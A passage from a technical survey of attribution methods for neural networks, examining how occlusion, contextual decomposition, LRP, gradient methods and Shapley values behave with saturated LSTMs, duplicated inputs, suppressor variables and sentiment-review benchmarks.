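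The gradient methods fail on the stack network because the formula gives tanh such large inputs that its slope is practically zero. To see how this effect grows, Hao varied the parameter u in the counter network for subsequences. Each letter moves its counter by tanh(u), so a larger u saturates the network more. For the input accb, the gradient methods assigned less relevance to the a and more to the b as u increased. From u = 8 on, gradient times input gave only zeros.

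Integrated gradients still worked at u = 64, but its heatmaps for u = 8, 16 and 64 looked different, even though the amounts by which the three networks move their counters differ by less than 0.001. In theory, the method gives identical heatmaps for any two networks that compute the same function. Hao concludes that this guarantee means little in practice. One possible explanation is that integrated gradients also evaluates the networks on fractions of letters, while the networks agree only on whole letters. At a tenth of a letter, the tanh is 0.66 for u = 8 (tanh(0.8)) and almost exactly 1 for u = 64 (tanh(6.4)). Like occlusion, the method depends here on inputs that never occur in the task.

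Hao also calls all the networks in the series identical classifiers, but the one with u = 0.6 is an exception. For accb, its score for "true" is 0.151, below the 0.245 that "false" would get.

For LRP, the test was to open the gates of the counting network less completely. A gate is σ(m), with m = 50 in the original network. The table shows how often LRP gave only zeros to an opening stretch of a string with equally many a's and b's:

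| m | Gate value | Network's accuracy (%) | Blank heatmaps for such stretches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 96.1 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 100 | 42.1 |
| 12 | 0.999994 | 100 | 99.8 |

With leaky gates, the counter never returns exactly to zero, so some relevance gets past it. At a gate value of 0.993, this almost eliminates LRP's worst fault on this network, but the network also loses the perfect accuracy that made it a good test.

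### Do trained networks look like this?

Trained LSTMs do learn to count. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav trained LSTMs to recognise strings of a's followed by equally many b's, and single memory cells rose and fell with the count. They argue that training can reach this solution fairly easily because it only has to push the gates to their limits. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect counters by proving that, in an idealised limit where the network saturates fully, an LSTM can recognise only languages that a counting machine can.

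But the trained counters are inexact because their gates are not quite saturated. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that goes up by 0.99 and down by only 0.98. Their network was trained on strings with up to 100 a's and began to make mistakes above 256. By comparison, a gate of σ(50) differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²².

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built an LSTM by hand for the same language, with gates saturated by biases of 127, and it is correct for strings of any length. They also trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best was trained on strings with up to 21 a's and failed from 73 onward. Its training loss matched the hand-built network's, at 0.358, so ordinary training did not favor the perfect solution. With a common penalty on large weights, the lowest loss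 they found near the hand-built network was about 37,200, compared with 42 near the trained one. They conclude that the training objective caused the failure, rather than bad luck in the search, although they could examine only small regions around the two networks.

Outside such counting tasks, gates seem to be even less extreme. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) reports that the gate values in a conventionally trained LSTM were spread fairly evenly, with no concentration near 0 or 1. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) did find several memory cells whose forget gate was almost always above 0.9, but none whose forget gate was consistently below 0.1. Even at 0.9, a forget gate leaves only 12% of the stored value after 20 steps.

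This evidence affects some of Hao's results more than others. The blank heatmaps of the gradient methods and LRP depend on extreme saturation, so they are probably rarer in trained networks. Occlusion's failure on the finite-state network requires a memory that erases itself at every step, and the 2015 analysis found no cell of that kind. Occlusion's failure on the stack network can occur without saturated gates. It requires only that the network treat a blank like some real symbol, which ordinary training does nothing to prevent.

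One kind of saturation does appear in trained counting networks. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) reports that the hidden state reaches its limits sooner than the counting requires, which keeps the gates steady but leaves the final classifier little information. In the hand-built counting network, the same saturation reduces occlusion's score for an a from 0.43 in aaabb to 0.03 in aaaaa. CD gives an a in aaaaa 0.23, by the same derivation as before, because half of its score comes from the effect the letter would have alone.

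It is less clear whether training can produce anything like the stack network. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), every recurrent network trained on nested sequences with two types of bracket failed to learn them. But in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained LSTMs to 100% accuracy on such sequences. Their sequences had at most 20 brackets, and the network only had to detect whether one bracket had been changed, which may be possible without a general stack.

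Jumelet and Zuidema call such networks "grey boxes" because perfect accuracy suggests which rules they use but not how their weights apply them. The researchers tested methods that score pairs of inputs, including a form of occlusion that removes two symbols at once. Each method should give its highest scores to the pairs that the grammar links. A grade of 1 means that the method always did, and 0.5 is chance.

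In one language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same. Occluding pairs of symbols with zeros scored 0.49, no better than chance, while replacing the pairs with symbols from valid strings scored 1.00. For the brackets, zeros scored 0.68, replacements that fit the remaining brackets scored 0.96, and swapping each bracket for the other type scored 1.00. So zeros are a poor replacement in trained networks too.

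The order reversed when Jumelet and Zuidema used English sentences and a version of RoBERTa trained to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Zeros scored 0.70, and words drawn at random from a large collection of text scored 0.52. These scores were measured against a grammatical analysis of each sentence, which the model need not follow, so the low score may reflect the model rather than the method. They consider the step from small artificial tasks to large language models an open problem.

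## Inputs that duplicate each other or matter only together

In Hao's counter network, occlusion gave both a's in aacb a score of zero, because either one is enough to form the pair with b. The simplest case of this problem is a function of two inputs that are each 0 or 1. OR outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and AND outputs 1 only if both are. When both inputs are 1, both functions output 1, and a baseline of 0 leads to these scores:

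| Function | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| AND | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

For OR, occlusion scores both inputs 0, even though the output would drop to 0 if both were removed. For AND, its scores add up to 2, twice the output. Shapley values, which average each input's effect over all the orders in which inputs can be added, add up to the output in both cases. But they are the same for both functions, so they don't distinguish inputs that can replace each other from inputs that need each other.

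Both cases occur in text. If a review calls a film "superb" and "a triumph", either phrase alone may be enough for the review to count as positive. The words in "not bad" are praise only when they appear together.

### Saturated units and closed gates

Networks rarely compute an exact OR, but a saturated unit comes close. Take tanh(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs at 3. The output is tanh(6) = 0.99999, and without one input it is still tanh(3) = 0.995. Occlusion therefore gives each input about 0.005, and the two scores together account for 1% of the output. CD's formula for two terms gives each input half:

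```
L(x1) = ½ [tanh(3) + tanh(6) − tanh(3)] = 0.50
```

Gradient times input does even worse than occlusion here, with about 0.00007 for each input, because the curve is almost flat at 6.

Saturation alone doesn't make occlusion fail. Sarpong and Commey give a one-input example that corresponds to the function 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The slope there is only 0.034, but removing the input lowers the output by 0.993, so occlusion gives the right score and gradient times input does not. If we add a second input of the same size, making the function 1 − e^(−5(x₁ + x₂)), occlusion fails. Its score for each input drops to 0.007 because the other input keeps the unit saturated.

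CD handles the saturated unit well because it averages over orders inside each σ and tanh. It does not average across a product of a gate and a signal, where anything that involves an input outside the chosen phrase goes to the remaining part. A network can also compute OR with a gate: it stores the first input, and the stored value closes the input gate so that the second adds nothing. The memory then holds x₁ + (1 − x₁)x₂. For AND, the first input can open a gate that lets the second through, which gives x₁x₂. With idealised gates, CD's rules lead to these scores:

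| How the network computes it | Occlusion | CD |
|---|---|---|
| OR, in one saturated unit | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| OR, the first input closes a gate | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| AND, in one saturated unit | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| AND, the first input opens a gate | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

With gates, CD makes the opposite mistake to occlusion. It gives each duplicate full credit and gives no credit to inputs that work only together. Generalised CD, in the main setting of Jumelet and colleagues, would give the two inputs scores of 1 and 0 for the gated OR, and 0 and 1 for the gated AND. These scores add up to the output, but one input looks irrelevant each time.

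### Removing inputs in pairs

To find out whether two inputs duplicate or need each other, we can remove them separately and together:

```
I_ij = f(x) − f(without i) − f(without j) + f(without both)
```

For OR this interaction score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for AND it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the function only adds its inputs, the score is 0. The saturated unit gets −0.99, almost the same as OR. When the inputs raise the output, a negative score means their effects overlap, and a positive score means they raise it more together than the sum of their separate effects.

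With two inputs, an occlusion score equals the Shapley value plus half of the interaction. The score is ½ − ½ = 0 for OR and ½ + ½ = 1 for AND. Occlusion therefore gives too little credit to inputs that overlap and too much to inputs that matter only together.

Scoring pairs takes many more passes through the model. A text of 20 words takes 211 passes: one for the original, 20 for the single words and 190 for the pairs. A text of 1,000 words takes about 500,000. Pairs are also not always enough. If three inputs are copies of one another, removing any two leaves the third, so all the single scores and all the interaction scores (1 − 1 − 1 + 1) are zero.

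The Shapley interaction index solves this by averaging the four-term formula's results over different selections of the other inputs present. With three copies, a pair scores −1 when the third copy is absent and 0 when it is present, so the average is −½. But the exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of inputs, and 20 inputs have 1,048,576 subsets.

This is feasible for short inputs. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) analysed models that return a probability for each of several options, and found that interaction indices detected redundant evidence even through an interface that rounds the probabilities to two decimals. The large size of the effect probably helps, since a perfect duplicate scores −1 and rounding can change a four-term score by at most 0.02. The same rounding can erase an occlusion score of 0.005.

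For longer inputs, one can estimate Shapley values by sampling. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, use such estimates to rank the sentences of a text, so that a language model has to read only the highest-ranked ones. They report that leave-one-out, which is occlusion of one sentence at a time, gives duplicated sentences scores near zero, and that averaging over many combinations avoids this. With about ten sentences, they draw 50 random orders. For ten sentences at that setting, their theorem guarantees only that the sampling error is below about half of the full range of possible values, with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case bound, and they recommend drawing more orders.

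Sometimes even sampling takes too much compute. *Compositional RL* (2026) scores language models by what each adds to a team. Every evaluation means running a whole team on a task, so the paper estimates the Shapley value with leave-one-out.

### Can interaction scores recover a grammar?

Jumelet and Zuidema tested interaction scores on their "grey boxes", networks trained to 100% accuracy on artificial languages. These languages included nested brackets, the identity language (strings that begin with two identical symbols) and palindromes (strings whose second half mirrors the first in capital letters, as in abBA).

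An LSTM with 20 hidden units had to tell valid strings from strings in which one symbol had been changed. To do this perfectly, it presumably had to compare the symbols that the grammar links: the first two symbols, each opening bracket and its closing bracket, or each letter and its mirror image. For each linked symbol, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked its interactions with all the other symbols. The higher the linked partner ranks, the closer the method's grade is to 1, and 0.5 is again chance level.

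They compared several ways of scoring a pair:

- Group ablation removes both symbols and takes the change in output.
- Archipelago keeps only the pair, replaces everything else, and compares the output with that for a fully replaced string.
- The Shapley interaction index averages the four-term formula, and the Shapley-Taylor index is a variant that satisfies further axioms.
- The Hessian method uses second derivatives, which measure how the slope for one symbol changes with another symbol.
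- Integrated Hessians adds up such derivatives on the way from a baseline to the input.

The table compares two baselines, zeros and symbols from other valid strings:

| Method | Identity: zeros | Identity: valid strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: valid strings | Palindromes: zeros | Palindromes: valid strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
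| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The Hessian method needs no baseline and scored 0.93, 0.41 and 0.52 on the three languages. Small transformers gave similar results to the LSTMs.

The baseline matters more here than the formula. With a baseline of zeros, even the computationally intensive Shapley indices score at about chance level on brackets and palindromes. With symbols from valid strings, simple group ablation matches them. The right baseline also depends on the method, since Archipelago recovered the identity rule perfectly with replacements from corrupted strings but scored only 0.24 with replacements from valid ones.

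Group ablation is not the four-term formula, because it doesn't subtract what each symbol does separately. The difference is clear when each removed bracket turns into the other type, the baseline that gave perfect scores on the bracket language. Changing both members of a matching pair leaves the string valid, while changing two brackets from different pairs makes it invalid. If the network outputs 1 for valid strings and 0 for invalid ones, the scores are:

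| Brackets changed | Change in output | Four-term formula |
|---|---|---|
| A matching pair | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 |
| Two from different pairs | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |

The four-term formula ranks the matching pair first. Group ablation, as the paper defines it, would rank that pair last, so its perfect score makes sense only if the smallest change was ranked as the strongest interaction. The table also shows why Jumelet and Zuidema grade the rankings of interactions rather than their sizes. Brackets from different pairs interact too, because the validity of a string is a large AND over all its pairs.

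On English sentences, the Shapley interaction index was less sensitive to the baseline than group ablation was. Using random words instead of zeros reduced group ablation almost to chance, but it lowered the index only from 0.75 to 0.71. Jumelet and Zuidema had to limit the sentences to 14 words to compute the index exactly, because even a 14-word sentence has 16,384 subsets of words.

They didn't test CD because, they explain, the versions that measure interactions allow only neighbouring symbols to interact, and the outer brackets of `([])` are not neighbours. But CD's rules depend only on whether the current symbol at each step belongs to the chosen set, so it seems possible to choose two distant symbols. It is unknown whether CD would recover these grammars. The gated AND gives some reason to doubt its scores for single symbols, although CD does assign a joint effect when the chosen set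 contains both inputs.

### Facts that appear twice in a document

Language models often receive the same information more than once. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables in *One Fact, Many Places*. Each question comes with an annotated location for every fact its answer requires. In one standard collection, 19.5% of the sampled questions had another copy of a required fact elsewhere in the document, typically a sentence that repeats a number from a chart. Financial reports had the most copies.

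Yuan and colleagues then tested what happens when a mask covers the annotated location. Each input had six pages, always including a copy of the fact. They covered either the annotated location or all known copies with grey boxes, or with a placeholder word for the model that reads only text. The table shows how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct:

| Model | Correct answers | Annotated location masked (%) | All copies masked (%) |
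|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2 | 31.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0 | 20.0 |

For 41% to 56% of the answers, masking only the annotated location left the answer unchanged, but masking every copy of the fact made it wrong. Leave-one-out would have scored the annotated location as irrelevant in these cases. When the fact appeared only once, only 11% to 33% of correct answers stayed correct after it was masked. Random masks of the same size changed at most about 10% of answers, so the errors come mainly from losing the fact.

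The samples are small. Some facts also stayed visible in a figure or logo after all the masking, which partly explains why GPT-6.1 Sol still answered correctly so often. These visible facts make the reported effect smaller than it would be with complete masks.

The researchers also tried ContextCite, a method that hides many random selections of text blocks and fits a linear model to the results. It split the credit much as a Shapley value would. With a copy present, the annotated block received about a third of the score such a block gets as the only source. All the copies together received about as much as a single source.

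One remedy is to find the copies first and mask them together. A model writes down the fact, searches the document for places that might repeat it, and checks each one. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this reduced the share of answers that survived masking from 86% to 38%. Masking the whole text blocks that contained the annotated copies reduced it to 24%. The method avoids trying every subset, but it works only if the search finds the copies. It also can't identify which of two copies the model read, because masking either one or both gives the same results whichever one the model used.

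### Agents that do the same work

Leave-one-out has the same weakness when the inputs are language models working as a team. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents independently answer parts of 50 medical questions, then combined their answers. A judge awarded points against a list of criteria. With only three agents, the researchers could score every combination and calculate exact Shapley values, which they used as the ground truth.

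Leave-one-out scores differed from the Shapley values by 15.08 points per question on average, adding up the differences for all agents. The two methods' rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.575, where 1 means identical rankings. When each agent had an exact duplicate, the correlation fell to 0 and the average difference rose to 21.18 points.

Removing an agent that has an exact duplicate never changes the score, so the leave-one-out formula gives every agent zero. The error of 21.18 is therefore what one gets by ignoring the agents altogether. Even without duplicates, leave-one-out removed less than a third of that error.

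One of their cases shows why. Three agents, A, B and C, had Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0 points, but leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0. Jiang and colleagues present this as an error that occurs even without redundancy. But if C never affected the score, A alone would earn 6 points, B alone would earn 14, and both together would earn 14. B's answer then already covers everything in A's, so agents can overlap even when they have different tasks. The interaction between A and B is 14 − 14 − 6 + 0 = −6, and half of it, −3, is each one's leave-one-out score minus its Shapley value.

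Jiang and colleagues propose having a language model trace which statements in the team's conversation support the final answer, instead of removing anything. This reduced the error to 6.61 and took one run of the team per question, compared with four for leave-one-out and seven for exact Shapley values. Duplicates still cause errors. In one case, A and B both made the correct diagnosis, but the tracing found only A's contribution, so the answer appeared to depend on A when either diagnosis would have been enough.

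### Is zero the right score for a duplicate?

A score of zero is correct if it measures whether the output would change without an input. If a document states a fact twice, removing just one of the statements doesn't change the answer. Yuan and colleagues accept this, and call a masked location "unnecessary" when the answer stays the same. But they consider it an error to conclude from this that the answer doesn't depend on the document, to reject a valid citation of that location, or to drop the location from the annotations.

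*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) goes further and treats the Shapley value's behaviour as the mistake. Its example is two models that always give the same response, as in the OR case. Each gets a Shapley value of ½, although each is fully redundant given the other. That ½ is misleading for someone deciding whether to keep paying for one of the two, who would find 0 the useful number.

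Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, build this view into a method called RISE. It scores each part of a prompt by the information it provides about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. In their example, a person asks the way to a café. A says to turn left, B repeats it, and the person turns left. Sengupta and colleagues say A should get most of the credit and B almost none. But under their own theorem, exact duplicates each score zero, so in theory A gets no credit either. RISE then rescales the scores to add up to 1, so the other parts of the prompt get all the credit for a decision that A and B caused.

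Their experiments also give little reason to prefer RISE to leave-one-out. They gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, questions about short passages and added overlapping passages to 30 prompts. Both methods averaged the same score, 0.0139, for splitting credit among the overlapping passages. Both also scored 3.79 on a test of how much more the answer's log-probability falls when the two highest-scoring parts are removed than when the two lowest-scoring parts are.

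A score of zero is defensible only for one deletion at a time. In the OR example, deleting either input leaves the output unchanged, but deleting both changes it. Two zeros in a heatmap wrongly suggest that both can be deleted. Someone who shortens a prompt by deleting every part that scores zero could delete every copy of a fact the answer needs. Recomputing the scores after each deletion, as in Hao's deletion test, prevents this, because the remaining copy's score rises from 0 to 1 once the other is gone. A reader who sees only the first heatmap would need the interaction score of −1 to know that the two inputs duplicate each other.

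## An input that only cancels noise

Occlusion can give a score of zero to an input that carries the answer if another input duplicates it. It can also make the opposite error and give a nonzero score to an input that is unrelated to the answer. The standard example is a suppressor variable, which helps a model only by cancelling noise in another input.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example that goes back to a 2014 paper on brain imaging led by Stefan Haufe. A model has to recover a signal z, which is 1 or −1. One sensor measures the signal plus noise, and a second sensor measures only the noise:

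```
x1 = z + η
x2 = η
best model:   f(x) = x1 − x2 = z
```

A model that had only x₂ could do no better than guess. But subtracting x₂ from x₁ removes the noise and makes every prediction correct.

If z = 1 and η = 0.5, the inputs are 1.5 and 0.5, and the output is 1. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output to −0.5, and setting x₂ to zero changes it to 1.5, so the occlusion scores are 1.5 and −0.5. The second score makes x₂ look like evidence against the answer. If η = −0.8, the inputs are 0.2 and −0.8, and the scores are 0.2 and 0.8, so x₂ gets four fifths of the credit even though it measures only noise.

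Wilming and colleagues did not include CD, but we can derive its scores. If x₁ is the chosen phrase, the relevant part is x₁ times its weight, and the term for x₂ goes to the remaining part. The model has no nonlinear function, gate or bias, so CD's other rules don't apply. CD therefore also gives 1.5 and −0.5, as do gradient times input, LRP and the Shapley value with a zero baseline.

The function x₁ − x₂ is also the perfect solution to the subtraction task of Arras and colleagues. In that task, the expected scores would be 1.5 and −0.5, because the second number lowers the correct answer. A method that receives only the model and one input must give the same scores in both situations, so if it passes the subtraction test, it must also give the suppressor a nonzero score. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about weights in general. Weights that cancel noise in correlated inputs would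 combine separate pieces of evidence if the inputs were independent.

### When the inputs share only part of their noise

Wilming and colleagues then let the noise in the two inputs differ. The noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c, and it follows a normal distribution. They derive the best linear classifier and two measures of how much each input matters to it. The first measure sets the input's weight to zero, which for this model is the same as occlusion with zeros. The second shuffles the input's values among the examples. Both record the average increase in squared error, not the change in a single output:

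```
weights:     w1 = α        w2 = −α · c · s1/s2        α = 1 / √(1 + (c · s1/s2)²)

removal:     x1:  2α − α² + α² · s1² · (2c² − 1)      x2:  α² · c² · s1²
shuffling:   x1:  2α + 2α² · c² · s1²                 x2:  2α² · c² · s1²
```

Removal and shuffling both give zero for x₂ if c = 0 and a positive result for any other correlation. With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. Removal gives 1.02 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, and shuffling gives 1.91 and 0.51. Shuffling always gives twice the removal result for x₂, because it leaves the noise in x₁ uncancelled and adds an equal amount of new noise.

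Looking only at the top-ranked inputs does not reliably exclude suppressors. Wilming and colleagues give a case in which the weight of x₂ is about twice that of x₁ (c = −0.8, s₁² = 1, s₂² = 0.15). Much of this difference comes from the units, since x₂ has small values and needs a large weight to cancel anything. In the same case, the removal formula gives 0.73 for x₁ and only 0.12 for x₂. But the ranking can still be wrong for a single prediction, as the scores of 0.2 and 0.8 show.

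### Methods that give the suppressor zero

A few methods give x₂ exactly zero in this setting, and all of them use the data as well as the model. Pattern, the method from the 2014 paper, takes the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the first example, the output is z, which varies with x₁ but not with x₂. M-plots average the output over all examples with a given value of x₂, and this average is always zero. FIRM measures how much that average varies, so it also gives zero. One form of the Shapley value, which divides up the share of variance that the model explains, gives zero too, but only if the model is not retrained for each set of inputs.

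Replacing an input with values that fit the other inputs also uses the data, but it doesn't give zero. Suppose the noise η has a standard normal distribution. If x₁ is 1.5, η is either 0.5, with z = 1, or 2.5, with z = −1. The first is about 20 times as likely, so the average output without x₂ is 0.905.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Information about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with zeros | 1.5 | −0.5 | none |
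| CD (derived) | 1.5 | −0.5 | none |
| Occlusion with fitting replacements | 1.0 | 0.095 | distribution of each input given the other |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 | covariances of the inputs |

The 0.095 is small because x₁ alone points to the right answer. In the rare case where the noise was 2.5, the same calculation gives x₂ a score of −1.905. In that case x₁ is misleading, and x₂ corrects it. So although x₂ is unrelated to z on its own, it is informative once we know x₁.

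Like the method of Li and Ting, Pattern can't distinguish an input that the model uses from an exact copy that the model ignores. It also describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, so its scores for x₁ and x₂ are the same for every prediction.

### Benchmarks with known suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023), Wilming, Budding and colleagues studied the problem on 100 synthetic datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that separated the two classes lay in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class lay in the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left.

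The grade was the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random pixel with signal scores higher than a random pixel without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. When the signal was strong enough for almost perfect classification, Pattern and FIRM came close to 1. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, stayed near 0.6, as did two methods that shuffle pixels. LRP and an approximation of the Shapley value were in between.

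The benchmark didn't test occlusion or CD. But on a one-layer network, both give the same scores as the basic LRP rule, so LRP's moderate grade should apply to them too.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the benchmark to non-linear tasks. Networks classified images containing T-shaped and L-shaped Tetris pieces on noisy backgrounds. Smoothing the noise correlates the pixels around a piece with those under it, which makes the surrounding pixels suppressors. Smoothing lowered the grades of the 16 methods in most settings. In two of the four tasks, an edge filter that doesn't use the network did better than nearly all of them on smoothed backgrounds. The benchmark again left out occlusion and CD. The most similar methods tested were pixel shuffling and sampled Shapley values with a zero baseline.

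In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen adapt Pattern to such tasks by fitting a linear model around one prediction and then converting its weights in a similar way. On XAI-TRIS, their method assigned less relevance to unrelated pixels than other methods did. The group also built *GECOBench* (2024), a text benchmark that uses a gender-balanced dataset to measure how well explanations of gender classifiers perform.

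Suppression may not be the main reason that unrelated parts of photographs get high scores. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using three versions of the data. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it was uninformative but could act as a suppressor. The third had no watermarks.

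The networks trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark. Their AUROC for separating cats from dogs fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was uninformative. Yet all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average relevance, whichever version the network was trained on. Whether the watermark was informative in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in its relevance.

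The scores barely reflected a large difference in what the networks had learned, which is a problem even for those who only want to explain the model. Some of the relevance may still be faithful, because networks that had never seen a watermark did react to it. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The researchers blame salience, and pixel values in particular. When they reversed the colour coding so that bright pixels had low numbers, several methods gave the watermark less relevance than they gave the same area without it. The researchers didn't test occlusion, but occlusion with a zero baseline also tends to give larger scores to larger numbers.

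### Does the model use x₂?

One side of the dispute says yes, because the formula contains x₂ and changing it changes the output. If η has a standard normal distribution, a classifier with only x₁ is right 84% of the time, while the model with both inputs is always right. Chen and colleagues think being true to the model is the best choice for most uses of explainable AI. *AttributionLab* (2023) takes the same side and, like Hao, tests methods on networks designed by hand.

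Haufe and colleagues doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning here. If the noise itself rises by 1, both sensors show it, and the output stays the same. The output is statistically independent of x₂. Occlusion finds an effect only because it changes x₂ and leaves x₁ alone, which never happens in the data.

The two sides describe different experiments, one that changes a number in the program and one that changes the noise in the world. Janzing and colleagues also draw this distinction. If a score is meant to explain the program, −0.5 is correct, but it is a mistake to conclude from it that x₂ is related to z. Wilming, Budding and colleagues grant that an input's influence on the output can be useful for debugging, but they consider it insufficient without knowledge of the training data.

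Each kind of score can lead to a bad decision. A developer who wants to drop unneeded inputs might see that Pattern gives x₂ a score of zero, delete it, and raise the error rate from 0% to 16%. Occlusion would prevent that mistake. But a regulator who finds a high occlusion score on a protected attribute such as sex could not tell from the score whether the model is discriminating or removing the attribute's effect from another input.

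Wilming, Budding and colleagues give a medical example of the second kind. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in both sexes, but the marker's normal level differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees a high score for sex may think that sex affects the risk of disease, or may reject a sound model. Removing sex from the model would leave the marker uncorrected and probably cause more false alarms for the sex with the higher normal level.

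A suppressor's score is even less useful to someone looking for causes, because changing the suppressor can alter the prediction but not the disease. Excluding suppressors isn't enough to find causes, though. In the example with two sensors, Pattern gives all the relevance to x₁, which is an effect of z, and treating a symptom need not cure the disease, however strongly the two are associated.

### Why a test of association is not enough

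Haufe and colleagues' statistical association property requires that any input with a nonzero score be associated, on its own, with the target. This rules out nonzero scores for suppressors, but also for inputs that matter only in combination. In one XAI-TRIS task, each image has both pieces, each added to the background with a positive or negative sign, and the class depends on whether the signs match. Each piece is positive half the time in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Under a strict reading of the property, every pixel should score zero. Clark, Wilming and Haufe count the pieces as important anyway, because the pieces define the class by construction.

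Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge that looking at inputs one at a time is insufficient, and propose using causal knowledge instead. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes:

```
G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + U
```

G is the measured glucose, C is the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise. Before the test, 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they ate. When G is 140, the model gives a probability of diabetes above 90% if C was 60, but below 3% if C was 100, because the large breakfast explains the high glucose. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast seem to protect against diabetes.

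Their method still considers combinations of inputs, but treats the other inputs as if someone had set them to their values. A glucose value set by hand reveals nothing about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. The information about breakfast counts towards the score for glucose instead.

A second example shows why the association property is necessary but not sufficient. In simulated patients who had fasted, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, yet ordinary Shapley values gave it a negative score. Because body mass index is associated with diabetes, any score for it satisfies the property, even one with the wrong sign. The causal version gave it a positive score.

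The drawback is that someone has to know which variables cause which, and this often takes expert knowledge. The method also requires two fitted models for each input and each combination of other inputs, so it currently works only for a few variables. A word in a sentence has no fixed causal role to draw in a diagram, so it is hard to see how the method would apply to the texts on which researchers use occlusion and CD.

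### The call to formalise explanations

Haufe and colleagues trace these problems to the order in which researchers work. Someone invents an algorithm, shows that it gives convincing results on a few examples, and never defines the question it is meant to answer. They propose starting with what users need to know, turning that into a formal problem, and then designing a method. Mathematical analysis and tests with known answers would follow, and improvements such as robustness would come last.

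They also object to grading methods by deleting the inputs with the highest scores. Deleting x₂ makes the model worse, so a method does better on this test if it highlights x₂. The test cannot settle whether a suppressor should get a score, because using it already presupposes that the effect of deleting an input is what matters.

Occlusion partly meets their demand, since we can state exactly what its formula measures. CD is more open to the criticism, because Murdoch and colleagues chose its rules for the bias and the output gate based on the results those rules gave, rather than deriving them from a definition of what a phrase contributes.

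## Film reviews, where both methods look good

Most of the evidence for occlusion and CD comes from reviews. In the paper with the arithmetic tasks, Arras and colleagues also tested the methods on an LSTM that sorts film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The network chooses the right class for 46% of sentences. Nobody knows the correct word scores for these reviews, so the researchers deleted words and measured how the network's accuracy changed.

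### Deleting up to three words

They used 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words and had each method score every word for the sentence's true class. If the network had classified a sentence correctly, they deleted the one, two or three words with the highest scores, which should make the accuracy fall. If it had classified the sentence wrongly, they deleted the words with the lowest scores, which should be the ones that misled it, so the accuracy should rise. They then rescaled the results so that deleting random words counts as 0 and deleting words according to the probability version of occlusion counts as 100:

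| Method | Highest scores first | Lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probabilities | 100 | 100 |
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, class scores | 96 | 50 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP-prop | 15 | 11 |
| LRP-abs | −1 | −1 |
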